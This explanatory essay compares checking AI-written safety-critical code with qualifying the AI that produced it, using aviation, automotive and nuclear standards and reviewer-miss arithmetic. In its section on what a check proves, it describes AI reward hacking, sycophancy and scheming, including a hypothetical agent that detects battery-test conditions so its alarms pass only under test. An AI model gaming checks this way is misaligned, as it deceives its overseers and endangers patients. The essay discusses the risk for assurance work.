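# Checking AI-produced safety work versus qualifying the AI that produced it

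## The choice between checking the work and assessing its producer

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write software, research and hazard analyses (systematic searches for how a system could cause harm and why) on which people's safety depends. Someone has to accept or reject that work before anyone relies on it. They can examine the work itself, gather evidence that the AI system does this kind of work well, or do some of each. Both cost time and money. If a company could safely rely on examining the work alone, it would not have to assess an AI system that the vendor may replace within months.

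The choice arises, for example, with an infusion pump, which delivers drugs or fluids into a patient's vein at a controlled rate. The pump can run on a battery, for instance while nurses move the patient between wards, and it must warn them before the battery runs out. Suppose the manufacturer asks an AI coding agent (a language model that can open files, edit them and run programs) to change the code that determines when an alarm sounds. The agent returns forty edited lines and reports that the tests pass. An engineer must then decide whether to use those lines in pumps.

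The *producer* here is the agent that did the job, defined by its model version, the instructions the company gave it and the tools it could use. If the company changes any of these, it has a different producer, even if the product name stays the same.

The *specification* is the statement of what the work must do, and the engineer checks the work against it. For a pump's battery alarm, it might require warnings at 30, 15, 5 and 1 minutes of remaining charge, the standard sequence on Fresenius Kabi's Ivenix large volume pump.

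A *defect* is a fault or omission in the work that matters for its intended use, and the Ivenix pump has had several. In February 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, warned in *Infusion Pump Software Correction* that pumps running for long periods on battery could shut down without that sequence of warnings. Hospitals were to install software version 5.10.2, but it had its own defect. FDA's *Infusion Pump Correction* says the new version can make the pump report a false battery-health value, typically 69%, and set off an alarm that shuts the pump down within five minutes unless someone plugs it in. Fresenius Kabi had reported no serious injuries or deaths from this as of April 30. FDA does not attribute the code to an AI system, and people wrote faulty alarm logic long before AI could help them write code.

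Work can also meet every line of its specification and still contain a defect. In versions 5.9.2 and earlier of the same software, pausing the alarm's sound 70 or more times left the pump nonfunctional, as Healthcare Purchasing News reported in *Fresenius Kabi Issues Letter About High-Risk Issue With Infusion System Software* (2025). A specification that only listed alarm times would not have ruled this out. Its writers would also have had to anticipate that a nurse might silence one alarm 70 times.

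A *downstream check* is an examination of finished work before someone relies on it. The engineer could drain a simulated battery and time the alarms, ask a colleague or a second AI model to read the forty lines, or try to prove mathematically that the pump never shuts down unannounced. She could also check more than the lines that changed. ICU Medical recalled its Plum Solo pump in April 2026 because the pump could start a delivery without showing an alert that a setting had crossed a soft limit. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Plum Solo Precision IV Pump* (2026) lists the cause as "Software Design Change".

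*Producer qualification* is evidence, gathered separately from the piece of work, that the producer does this kind of work well enough. The company might give the same agent two hundred past alarm changes with known pitfalls and count how often the agent falls into them. The engineer learns very little about that rate from the forty lines in front of her, however carefully she reads them.

AI-written code already runs in devices of this kind. RunSafe Security, which sells protection for embedded software (the software built into equipment), found that 83.5% of its survey respondents had put AI-generated code into production systems, according to Design Development Today's *Report Details AI and Security Gaps for Embedded Software*. In software generally, Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*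 (2026). The AI developer Anthropic put the AI-generated share of contributions to its own codebase at more than 90% for September, but Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that Anthropic's filing does not define a contribution and that no outside party has verified the figure. Broader samples give lower numbers. The 15,000 professional developers surveyed for JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reported that agents fully wrote about 47% of their code on average. UA.News's *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* summarises a study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard, which found that AI agents accounted for only 10.8% of requests to merge code at more than 700 companies as of March 2026.

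### How engineers and compilers earn trust

People routinely rely on work they have not fully checked. The owner of a new bridge does not recalculate every beam, because a licensed engineer has signed the drawings. The licence requires a degree, some years of supervised practice and an examination. If the engineer is careless, the licensing board can withdraw the licence and the client can sue.

The examination covers a tiny part of the engineer's later work. It works as evidence because human ability is fairly regular, so a candidate who can size one beam can usually size a slightly different one, and can still do it months later. An examination cannot show whether the engineer will take care in routine work and turn down jobs beyond her competence, and liability covers that. Many American states exempt engineers employed by manufacturers from licensing, so the people who program a pump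 may hold no licence. Their employer then relies on degrees, references, supervision and a record of past projects, which support much the same inference about their future work.

Engineers trust compilers on a different basis. A compiler translates the source code people write into instructions a processor can run, and hardly anyone reads the result. Given the same source code and settings, a particular version normally produces the same instructions, so evidence about it accumulates. A test that the version passed last year still applies today, and a fault that one user finds exists in every copy, so the vendor can publish it and other users can avoid the code that triggers it. Engineers on safety projects often freeze the compiler version for this reason. Safety standards define a formal procedure, called tool qualification, for deciding when engineers may rely on a software tool's output.

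An AI model fits neither pattern well, because its ability can be uneven across tasks that look alike to a person. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), observes that AI systems are generally much better at tasks their developers have worked hard on, and that automating a task can require effort specific to it, such as setting up the right tools and training. An AI's competence then depends on where its developers put their effort, which the engineer at the pump company cannot see. An agent might program the countdown to the five-minute alarm perfectly but fail to handle a battery swap during it. A human programmer who made that mistake would probably have struggled with the countdown too. Licensing depends on inferring from an exam how someone will perform in practice, and that inference is weaker for an AI.

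The output also varies between runs. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of text, and the software around it usually picks one by chance, so identical requests can produce one sound program and one defective one. A company can turn off the random choice, but small differences in how the servers do the arithmetic may still change the result, and so may rewording the request. Evidence about such a producer is therefore a rate, such as three defective changes in two hundred. A list of known faults is less useful than it is for a compiler, because a fault seen in one run may not recur in the next, and a different one may appear instead.

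An assessment of a producer can also go out of date when a new version replaces it. *November Inflection* (2026), an essay on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, dates a turning point in AI programming to November 2025, when Anthropic released its model Opus 4.5. The essay credits the model together with Claude Code, the program through which it reads and edits files, which is a good reason to count the tools as part of the producer. It also quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who said the new models crossed "an invisible capability line". These are practitioners' impressions, not measurements, and they concern an improvement. But after an upgrade, the company's record of two hundred alarm changes would still describe the old producer. A newer model that does better on average may do worse on battery alarms, and the company would have to run the changes again to find out.

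An AI model is easier to examine than a person in one respect, because a company can put it through a thousand trials over a weekend and discard the results, while no engineer would sit the same examination a thousand times. Nothing comparable can substitute for liability. A patient's family can sue the manufacturer, and the manufacturer can dismiss the engineer who accepted the change, but neither possibility gives the model a reason to take care.

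### What a check proves depends on the producer

In his essay, Carlsmith asks whether AI systems could safely do alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. His framing also applies to the pump. A process P produces an output O, and a person wants to know whether O has a property X. Carlsmith calls an evaluation output-focused to the extent that the person examines O, and process-focused to the extent that she examines P. For example, someone who wonders whether a string theory textbook is accurate and up to date can read it and try to understand its claims, which is output-focused. Or she can rely on the reputation of the professors who wrote it and on its peer review, which is process-focused.

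Downstream checks are output-focused evaluation, and producer qualification is process-focused evaluation. Peer review does not fit this mapping exactly, because the reviewers who read the manuscript did a downstream check, while a buyer who knows only that reviewers approved the book relies on the process.

Carlsmith points out that real evaluations usually mix the two, and his examples show how hard they are to separate. A police investigator hears Bob's account of the night of a murder and concludes that Bob is probably telling the truth because the account is detailed and consistent. Detail and consistency are features of the output, but they count in Bob's favour only because the investigator believes that Bob could not invent a false story that good. If Bob were a superintelligence, he could, and the investigator might learn much less from checking the same story just as thoroughly.

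The other example, which is more like the pump, is an employer reviewing an employee's code for bugs. The review might be thorough enough to catch every innocent mistake and still miss a bug that the employee has deliberately hidden. The evaluation as a whole can still work if the employer also has good evidence that the employee is not hiding bugs.

A passed check is evidence that the work is sound to the extent that defective work would have failed it. How often defective work fails depends on the kind of defects it contains, and that depends on who or what produced it. Code reviewers learned where to look from decades of human mistakes. Suppose the pump company knows from experience that its reviewers find most of the defects in code written by its own staff. That rate depends on both the reviewers and the staff, so the company cannot simply apply it to an agent that may make different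 kinds of mistakes.

The difference need not involve intent to deceive. Carlsmith calls it *scheming* when AI systems actively work against human control in pursuit of power, and he sets that possibility aside for much of his argument because evaluation can fail without it. An AI system may play to the evaluator's biases, which he calls sycophancy. It may also cheat to earn a good evaluation, for example by bypassing unit tests (small automatic tests of individual parts of a program), which he calls reward hacking. On the pump, an agent could detect the battery test's conditions and sound the alarms on time only under those conditions. The message that the tests pass is therefore weaker evidence from a producer that sometimes does this than from one that never does.

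A review that is good enough for a colleague's work may not be good enough for the work of an equally skilled AI system. Carlsmith argues, in the case of research, that the everyday practice of accepting colleagues' work after a review shows only that people can evaluate *human-produced* work well enough. The reviewer often has good evidence that a colleague was mostly trying to do the job properly, though it is so ordinary that nobody lists it as part of the review. Such evidence may be harder to obtain for an AI system, and without it the examination of the work has to be correspondingly stronger. Carlsmith's argument is conceptual, and he does not quantify how much stronger.

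A strong enough check can make the producer's identity irrelevant. If the alarm logic had so few possible inputs that the engineer could run every combination, the result would hold no matter who had written the code, provided the specification was right. Carlsmith takes a similar view of the hardest case. He thinks getting safe, expert-level research out of AI systems that do scheme would probably require strong output-focused methods in particular. But few checks on real software come close to covering every possible input, and most work falls somewhere between the forty lines and the string theory textbook.

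When people cannot check the work well, they have to rely more on evidence about its producer. Carlsmith treats gathering this evidence as a problem of generalisation. Suppose people can reliably mark physics problems of difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not level 3. They can train an AI system on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, they have some evidence about how it will do on level 3. Producer qualification therefore still depends on downstream checks of earlier or easier work, in this case the marking of level 2. It also depends on the system behaving the same way when its work is no longer marked, and Carlsmith warns that the method fails if the system successfully manipulates the evidence about itself.

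How much evidence of either kind is enough depends partly on how much harm a wrong acceptance would do. Carlsmith notes that developers can try again after a bug ruins a training run, but may not be able to after a critical flaw in a safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use). The pump case falls between these two. Fresenius Kabi could write to its customers and prepare corrected software, but in the meantime it advised hospitals to keep the pumps plugged in and to send a registered nurse with any patient on critical infusions who had to be moved.

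## What safety standards require when a tool's output is or is not checked

Engineers had to decide how far to trust their tools long before they used language models. A code generator can put an error into a product, and a test program can miss one, so safety standards specify when a company must produce evidence about the tool itself. In aviation and in cars, this requirement depends largely on what people do with the tool's output.

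### The aviation rule

Makers of aircraft software usually follow DO-178C, a standard that the American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE published in 2011. It lists objectives, such as showing that the source code conforms to the coding standard, and companies must meet more of them when a software failure would be more dangerous. In the circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts DO-178C as one way, though not the only one, to comply with its regulations. A companion document, DO-330, describes how to qualify a tool.

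The Forum for Aeronautical Software, a group of the standards' users, explains the rule in *FTP1055 Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020). A company must qualify a tool when the tool eliminates, reduces or automates a process that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies the tool's output. The company does not have to qualify a tool that writes source code if people verify the code independently of the tool, or a tool that plays no part in showing that the company has met an objective.

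Aerospace companies, for example, typically do not qualify their compilers, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, because they verify the compiler's output when they test the finished program. Regulators accept this testing in place of qualifying the compiler.

When nobody verifies a tool's output, the amount of evidence required depends on what the tool could do wrong. The *DO-330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing* from LDRA, a vendor of testing software, paraphrases DO-178C's three criteria. Criterion 1 covers a tool that could insert an error because its output becomes part of the aircraft's software. Criterion 3 covers a tool that could only fail to detect an error, such as a program that checks whether source code follows the coding standard, when the company relies on it for that objective alone.

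Criterion 2 also covers tools that can miss errors but not introduce them, when the company uses a tool's result to justify reducing some other work. Suppose a static analyser, which examines code without running it, reports that no calculation can overflow, and the company then drops the tests that would have looked for overflows. *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) explains that this needs more evidence because DO-178C relies on several successive filters to catch errors, and the company has removed one of them.

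The criterion and the software level together determine one of five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5.

| Software level (worst effect of a failure) | Criterion 1: could insert an error | Criterion 2: could miss an error, and replaces other work | Criterion 3: could miss an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (catastrophic) | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B (hazardous) | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
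| C (major) | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D (minor) | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The levels differ greatly in the work they require. A TQL-1 tool has to meet 76 objectives and a TQL-5 tool 14, and at TQL-5 the company needs no evidence of how the tool was developed. The Forum for Aeronautical Software puts most tools at TQL-5. Its example of TQL-1 is a program that turns diagrams into source code for Level A software when nobody reviews the code against the diagrams.

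A language model that writes flight software falls under criterion 1, and the company can avoid qualifying it by verifying everything it writes. A model that reviews code is harder to exempt, because when a tool could miss an error, the independent verification has to confirm the activity that the tool replaces. If an AI reviewer reports no defects in forty lines of code, someone still has to review those lines. The AI review may find defects that people would have overlooked, but it doesn't reduce the required work until the company qualifies the model.

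The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1009 Qualification of Tools Used to Develop or Verify a Software Tool* (2017) explains that, under DO-330, a tool that could insert an error into a TQL-1 to TQL-4 tool needs the same qualification level as that tool, unless someone verifies its output. An engineer who asks a language model to write a small code generator, and then qualifies the generator at one of those levels, must therefore still verify the generator's code or qualify the model. The rule does not apply to TQL-5 tools, because nobody has to account for how they were developed.

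### Cars and general industry

Under part 8 of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, a company first rates a tool's impact. The rating is TI1 if the company can argue that a malfunction could neither introduce an error into the safety-related product nor let one go undetected, and TI2 otherwise. Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA Support for ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* notes that most tools are TI2.

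It then rates tool error detection, the confidence that the development process will prevent or catch the tool's errors. TD1 means high confidence, TD2 medium and TD3 anything lower. The two ratings determine the tool confidence level (TCL), as Validas' *What Is Tool Classification?* explains in full. Every TI1 tool gets TCL1. A TI2 tool gets TCL1 for a detection rating of TD1, TCL2 for TD2 and TCL3 for TD3. Tools at TCL1 need no qualification.

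The tool confidence level (TCL) expresses how much confidence in the tool the company needs, so it is lowest (TCL1) where other checks would catch the tool's errors. Siemens, which sells design software, instead describes TCL1 as a "high level of confidence". Both readings lead to the same practical result, but people often misread the name, and anyone who thinks TCL3 is the best grade will get the rule backwards.

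ISO 26262 offers four ways to qualify a tool rated TCL2 or TCL3. The company can point to earlier successful use, evaluate how the vendor developed the tool, validate the tool by testing it, or choose one developed to a safety standard. The methods it recommends most strongly depend on the product's automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which ranges from A to D. At ASIL D, the most demanding level, it favours validation and development to a safety standard.

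IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, sorts tools by function:

- T1 tools, such as text editors, produce nothing that contributes to the running program.
- T2 tools support testing or verification, so a fault in one could hide a defect but could not create one.
- T3 tools, such as compilers, produce output that contributes directly or indirectly to the running program.

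A language model that writes code would be T3, however thoroughly people checked its output. For T3 tools, the company needs evidence that the tool conforms to its specification or manual. Without that evidence, it must control the failures that the tool's faults could cause in the finished system, for example by running a second, differently produced version of the program alongside the first. The standard therefore allows even poorly understood tools, but it requires more than checking their output. The standards also use the word "qualification" differently. The Forum for Aeronautical Software warns that in IEC 61508 it refers to the quality a tool must have before anyone uses it.

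### Brake code, fully verified and spot-checked

Suppose a supplier has a language model write the 500 functions of a car's anti-lock brake controller. One of them must release the brake pressure on a wheel that is about to lock. The controller is rated ASIL D. The model could introduce an error into the code, so its tool impact is TI2.

In the first version of the project, engineers trace every function to the requirement it serves. People who did not prompt the model check every line against those requirements, and the supplier runs tests that other engineers wrote from the requirements without looking at the code. If the function that releases the pressure uses the wrong wheel's speed, a reviewer can catch the error by comparing the code with the requirement, and a test that locks one wheel at a time should fail. The supplier can therefore argue for TD1, which would put the model at TCL1,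 so the supplier would not have to qualify it.

In the second version, the engineers read 50 of the 500 functions, chosen at random, and rely on the model's own tests for the rest. If three functions are defective, there is a 73% chance that the engineers read none of them. The supplier can hardly claim even medium confidence that defects will be caught, so the model gets TD3 and TCL3. It now needs qualification, and the methods ISO 26262 favours at ASIL D are validating the model for this use or finding a vendor that developed it to a safety standard.

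The supplier used the same model in both projects and may have received identical code, so only the checking has changed. According to Semiconductor Engineering, the ratings depend on how a particular project uses the tool. A supplier therefore cannot carry TCL1 over from the first project to the second.

For equally critical aircraft software (Level A), the tool would need no qualification if its output were fully verified, but would need TQL-1 if its output were only spot-checked. DO-178C is less flexible than the automotive standard about cases in between. A car supplier that read only 50 of the 500 functions but ran thorough, separately written tests on all of them might argue for TD2. An aircraft supplier that did the same would not have completed the required reviews for the other 450.

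Because ISO 26262 is flexible, a supplier that wants to avoid qualification has an incentive to rate its own checks generously. Semiconductor Engineering's *For SoC ISO 26262 Compliance, Should All EDA Tools Be TCL1?* calls it a common misconception that the aim is to get every tool to TCL1.

### Who has to do the verifying

The standards also restrict who may verify the work. Under DO-178C, verification is independent when someone other than the item's developer carries it out, and a tool may do this instead of a person. More objectives require independence at higher software levels. ISO 26262 sets levels of independence for its confirmation reviews, which examine the main safety documents. Depending on the document and the ASIL, the reviewer must be a different person, someone from a different team, or someone from a department or organisation with separate management.

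US nuclear regulations similarly require that people other than the original designers verify a design, though the verifiers may work for the same organisation.

These rules leave open who the developer is when an engineer prompts a model and then reads the result. She did not write the code, but she chose the instructions and may have guided the model through several drafts, so she is likely to share its misunderstandings of the task. A cautious company would treat her and the model together as the developer and have someone else verify the code.

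Independence in this sense concerns who carries out a check. It does not guarantee that two checks miss different defects. For example, reviewers in separate departments may both miss a hazard because the requirement they work from omits it.

### Nuclear parts from ordinary suppliers

Nuclear plants face the problem with physical parts. US regulations require those who design and make safety-related components to have a strict quality assurance programme, known as Appendix B. Some suppliers dropped these programmes when utilities stopped building many new plants, according to the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) report *Guideline for the Utilization of Commercial Grade Items* (1988). A plant that needed a new relay might then find only an ordinary one from a catalogue.

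Commercial-grade dedication is the procedure for accepting such a part. The buyer identifies the part's *critical characteristics*, the measurable properties that matter for its safety function, and verifies them. For a relay, these might include its switching voltage and whether it still works during an earthquake. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Commercial-Grade Dedication*, the regulator then deems the part equivalent to one from a supplier with an Appendix B programme.

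The buyer can use four methods, singly or together. Special tests and inspections check the part itself after it arrives. In a supplier survey, trained auditors read the supplier's procedures and watch whether its staff follow them. In source verification, the buyer's inspector watches workers at the factory make or test the ordered items, which checks both the part and the supplier. The fourth method relies on the past performance of the supplier or of that type of item, without examining the current part or factory.

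NRC's *Inspection of Commercial-Grade Dedication Programs* instructs inspectors on the limits of each method. A buyer should not rely on a survey alone if the supplier has no documented quality controls. An industry-wide performance record is not enough by itself unless it directly concerns the critical characteristics and the intended use. The same objection would apply to a language model's good benchmark score, since it rarely concerns the particular kind of code a company wants to accept.

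Some characteristics cannot be verified on a finished part. For instance, the buyer may be unable to confirm the alloy inside a sealed relay without destroying the relay. In such cases, NRC expects the buyer to identify the characteristic beforehand and verify it during manufacture. Checking the finished part then cannot replace evidence about how the supplier made it.

The rule on sampling is the most relevant to spot checks. A buyer may test some items from a batch and accept the rest only with a documented technical basis. This includes evidence that the batch is uniform and that the supplier's controls are adequate, which the buyer confirms with a survey, past performance or earlier inspection results. A buyer can judge ninety relays by testing ten others because the same production line made them all to one design. The 500 brake functions are not such a batch, because each does a different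 job and a model can be better at writing some than others. Anyone spot-checking AI-written code therefore needs evidence about the AI that wrote it, and may need more evidence than the relay buyer needs about the supplier.

Dedication also went wrong in practice. The regulator's teams inspected plants' dedication programmes 13 times between 1986 and 1989 and found a common deficiency in how plants controlled them, according to NRC's *Licensee Commercial-Grade Procurement and Dedication Programs*. Plants were allowed to substitute their own verification for the supplier's quality programme, but a number of them had not kept up the programmes meant to ensure that parts were suitable.

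### Language models under these rules

People who apply the aviation rules to language models have mostly concluded that they must verify all the output. Peter Seres of Astra Labs, a company that sells AI-supported assurance software, calls qualification under DO-330 "currently not feasible for LLMs" in his talk *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs* (2025). He proposes instead recording which requirements, code, tests and documents came from a model and tracking whether someone has reviewed each one. Otherwise a generated test can end up among the human-written ones without the scrutiny it needs.

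He asserts this in his slides with little argument, and his company sells a product for that kind of tracking. But DO-330 supports his claim, at least for models that write code. Pothon explains that at TQL-4 and above, the developer must describe every function of the tool and verify that it matches the description. Nobody can write such a description for a general-purpose language model, because its behaviour comes from training and not from a design that an engineer could trace to requirements.

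Qualification is difficult even for conventional tools such as ESBMC, a research program that searches mathematically for violations of stated properties in software. The survey *ESBMC* (2026) lists several obstacles to using the program in certified aviation projects and names tool qualification as the most significant. DO-330 would require a document defining ESBMC's intended behaviour and limits, a verification plan, a process for handling anomalies, and controls to ensure that developers use the qualified version. Each release that changes what the program can do might need to be qualified again. A language model that its vendor hosts and updates would need the same work, with less cooperation from the vendor.

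The case against qualifying a model is weaker at TQL-5, where the applicant treats the tool as a black box. A company could in principle qualify a model for one narrow checking task if it can freeze the version and state precisely what the model must detect. Random variation in the model's answers would still be an obstacle, because a model that catches a given defect in nine runs out of ten does not meet a requirement to detect it.

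*Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that a team from Amazon Web Services and the automotive supplier AUMOVIO built around full verification. Engineers review every change, trace it to a requirement and check it against coding standards before it enters the codebase. In the paper's example, a function must reject engine speeds outside 800 to 6,000 revolutions per minute, and a comment in the code cites the numbered requirement that sets this range.

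The assistant has separate commands to generate, edit and verify code. An AI agent can call the verify command, but developers can also run it themselves on any code, because the model that wrote the code is poorly suited to decide whether it needs checking. Nine developers tried the assistant on production projects for two weeks. They reported using the verify command most, on both their own code and the model's.

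There are alternatives to full verification. In *Culture Clashes*, Thomas and Wagner (2026) classify uses of language models in safety-critical engineering by the model's autonomy, its impact and how well people can observe its output, and they compare the safeguards with those for traditional tools. They warn against both rejecting the models without good reason and relying on them too much.

Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, proposes choosing a separate acceptance rule for each unit of work. One option is a statistical gate, which accepts outputs under a rule with a previously measured error rate. It requires a fixed model configuration, a recurring kind of task and trusted reference answers, so it still relies on some evidence about the AI that produced the work. In a trial on the structural analysis of a wing spar, the main beam of a wing, Tan divided the work into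 17 units. An AI-written program that defined the spar's shape passed all 23 automatic checks at the first attempt. The calculated stresses also looked favourable, but there was not enough evidence that the calculation was sufficiently fine-grained, so Tan referred those criteria to an engineer's judgement instead of passing them. Tan does not claim that the spar is safe or that a regulator would certify the process.

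### Where the rule strains

All these exemptions depend on the verification being adequate. That is a fairly safe assumption for the compiler, because engineers know a good deal about how compilers fail. With a language model, the company may have completed every required step and still have checked very little.

In an example on one of Seres's slides, an engineer asks a model to write a test for a function that converts a sensor reading into a temperature. The test should compare the function's result with a correct value from another source. Instead, it gets that value by calling the same function, so it compares the result with itself and can never fail. The project's records would contain a requirement, a test for it and a pass. DO-178C has an objective that test procedures are correct, and a careful reviewer would catch this error, but the exemption then depends on that reviewer.

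Automatic checks can also make AI-written code look better than it is. Zinovyeva and colleagues scored generated functions with checkers that search the text for patterns, and the generated C code scored higher than the code AUMOVIO's engineers had written. They attribute this to the features the checkers score highly, not to better code. The checkers cannot track how data moves through a program, and the team says that production use requires established analysis tools.

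The requirements themselves may be wrong, as the infusion pump's would have been if they had only listed alarm times. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, reconstructs the argument by which following DO-178C is supposed to make software safe. The argument works only if a separate safety process has already put everything necessary for safety into the requirements. If the requirements overlook a hazardous state, a company can follow the standard perfectly and still correctly implement bad requirements. Tan makes the same point about automatic checkers, which may reliably apply a formal rule that omits part of what the engineers meant. The problem grows when a company also uses AI to write the requirements, because verifying code against the requirements doesn't show whether they are right.

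Companies also have little guidance on how much verification would be enough for code from a new kind of producer. Holloway and Graydon often could not determine why DO-178C includes a particular objective. The committee that wrote the standard broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but agreed much less about why, and less still about why an objective applies at one software level and not another. The standard does not derive its checks from a known defect rate in the code or a known miss rate for each review. A company that replaces its programmers with a language model therefore cannot work out from DO-178C whether the same checks are still enough.

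## How good a check must be to replace evidence about the producer

A short calculation shows whether a company's checks are good enough for a new producer, but it needs rates that few companies have measured.

### The share of accepted work that is defective

Suppose the agent at the pump company delivers 1,000 changes to alarm code and 100 of them are defective, so the producer's defect rate, p, is 10%. An engineer reviews every change. Her *miss rate*, m, is the share of defective changes that she accepts, and her *false alarm rate*, f, is the share of sound changes that she rejects. If m is 20% and f is zero, she accepts 20 defective changes and all 900 sound ones. The *residual defect rate*, which is the share of defective changes among those that go into pumps, is then 20 out of 920, or about 2.2%.

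In general, she accepts defective work at a rate of pm and sound work at a rate of (1 − p)(1 − f), so:

residual defect rate = pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f))

False alarms raise the residual defect rate, because they remove sound changes from what the engineer accepts. If she also rejected half of the sound changes, she would accept 20 defective changes and 450 sound ones, and the rate would rise to 4.3%.

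The table gives the residual defect rate for several producers and checks, assuming no false alarms.

| Producer's defect rate | Miss rate 20% | Miss rate 2% | Miss rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.02% | 0.001% |
| 10% | 2.2% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 16.7% | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 79.2% | 27.5% | 1.9% |

The same check can therefore leave very different amounts of risk, depending on the producer. A reviewer who misses 2% of defects is excellent by most standards, but more than a quarter of the work she accepts from the worst producer in the table is still defective.

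A check can replace evidence about the producer when its miss rate is low enough for the worst producer an engineer has to consider. If an engineer requires that at most one accepted change in 1,000 be defective, and has good evidence that p is no higher than 10%, the check can miss up to 0.9% of defects. If p could be 50%, it can miss only 0.1%, and if p could be 95%, only about one defect in 19,000. Unless the check misses nothing, she still needs some upper limit on p.

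Whatever p is, the average number of defective changes the engineer accepts cannot exceed m times the number of changes submitted. With a miss rate of 2%, 1,000 submissions put at most about 20 defective changes into pumps, even if every submission is defective. This limit may be enough for a company that cares about the total number of faults rather than the share of accepted changes that are defective. But it only helps if the number of submissions is fixed, and an AI agent can resubmit rejected work within minutes.

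### Retrying until the check passes

Suppose the agent fails a task 95% of the time and can retry until its work passes a check with the same 20% miss rate and no false alarms. Each attempt has a 5% chance of being sound and passing, and a 19% chance (a fifth of 95%) of being defective and passing, so it passes 24% of the time. The chance that ten attempts are all rejected is 0.76 to the tenth power, or about 6%, so the agent gets an answer accepted within ten tries about 94% of the time. But about 79% of accepted answers (19 out of 24) are wrong.

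A manager who sees only the accepted work would think the agent almost always succeeds. Retrying has let the agent get many more wrong answers accepted, but it has not made any single accepted answer less reliable, since 79% of the answers accepted at the first attempt were also wrong.

Retrying raises the error rate among accepted answers more when tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose the agent fails 5% of the time on 90 tasks and 95% of the time on another 10. With one attempt at each task, about 3% of the accepted answers are wrong, because the check rejects most of the agent's work on the hard tasks. With up to ten attempts, nearly all 100 tasks end with an accepted answer, but about 8% of those answers are wrong, because most of the additional answers come from the hard tasks.

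*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this effect on short programming exercises. Language models wrote many solutions to each exercise, and the exercise's original unit tests served as the check. The researchers then ran the accepted solutions through a much larger set of hidden tests. Accepted solutions from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often than those from stronger models. Even with unlimited retries, some weak models could not match what GPT-4o achieved in a single attempt.

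Stroebl and colleagues also calculated how many attempts to allow when accepting a wrong answer does harm. The best number was often below ten, even if computing was free. For a weak model, it could be zero when a wrong answer did more harm than a right one did good. The models date from 2024, and newer ones fail fewer such exercises. The problem remains wherever a producer often fails and the check is imperfect, so a company that allows retries should limit them and record how many each accepted change took.

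### Why a second check adds less than expected

The obvious remedy for a 20% miss rate is a second check. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of defects and the company accepts only what both approve. Multiplying the rates, which gives 4%, is the right way to calculate the share of defects that get past both only if the checks are independent, meaning that one reviewer missing a defect makes it no more likely that the other misses it.

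Some defects are harder to find than others, and this alone makes two reviewers' misses correlated. Suppose half of the defects are easy and half are hard, and any reviewer has a 2% chance of missing an easy one and a 38% chance of missing a hard one. Each reviewer's overall miss rate is still 20%. The chance that both reviewers miss a defect is 0.04% if it is easy (2% of 2%) and 14.4% if it is hard (38% of 38%). The average is 7.2%, nearly twice the 4% expected if their misses were independent.

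The second reviewer misses 36% of the defects that get past the first because 95% of those defects are hard. The relative gap widens as the company adds reviewers of the same kind. Three would together miss 2.7% of defects, whereas multiplying their individual miss rates gives 0.8%.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out this mathematics at NASA for *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program from one specification and the system runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. Their "intensity function" gives the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on each possible input. Even if programmers work separately, the probability that two randomly chosen versions fail together is the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of the intensity function. The failures are independent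 only if every input that occurs in use is equally hard.

The same equation applies to checks, with defects in place of inputs and reviewers in place of programs. In the example above, the variance is 0.18 squared, or 3.2%, which is the difference between 7.2% and 4%. Forbidding reviewers to talk to each other cannot remove this difference.

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption on real programs in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

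Of the 27 versions, 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight versions failed together.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not in a computer's rounded arithmetic. Others, when testing whether three points lie on a line, checked for an angle of zero but forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees. Shared mistakes occurred across both universities, and Knight and Leveson did not think any of them came from ambiguities in the specification.

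Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had misdescribed it. The study's conclusion was also narrower than people sometimes assume. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that versions of this program fail independently, but did not claim that a second version is useless.

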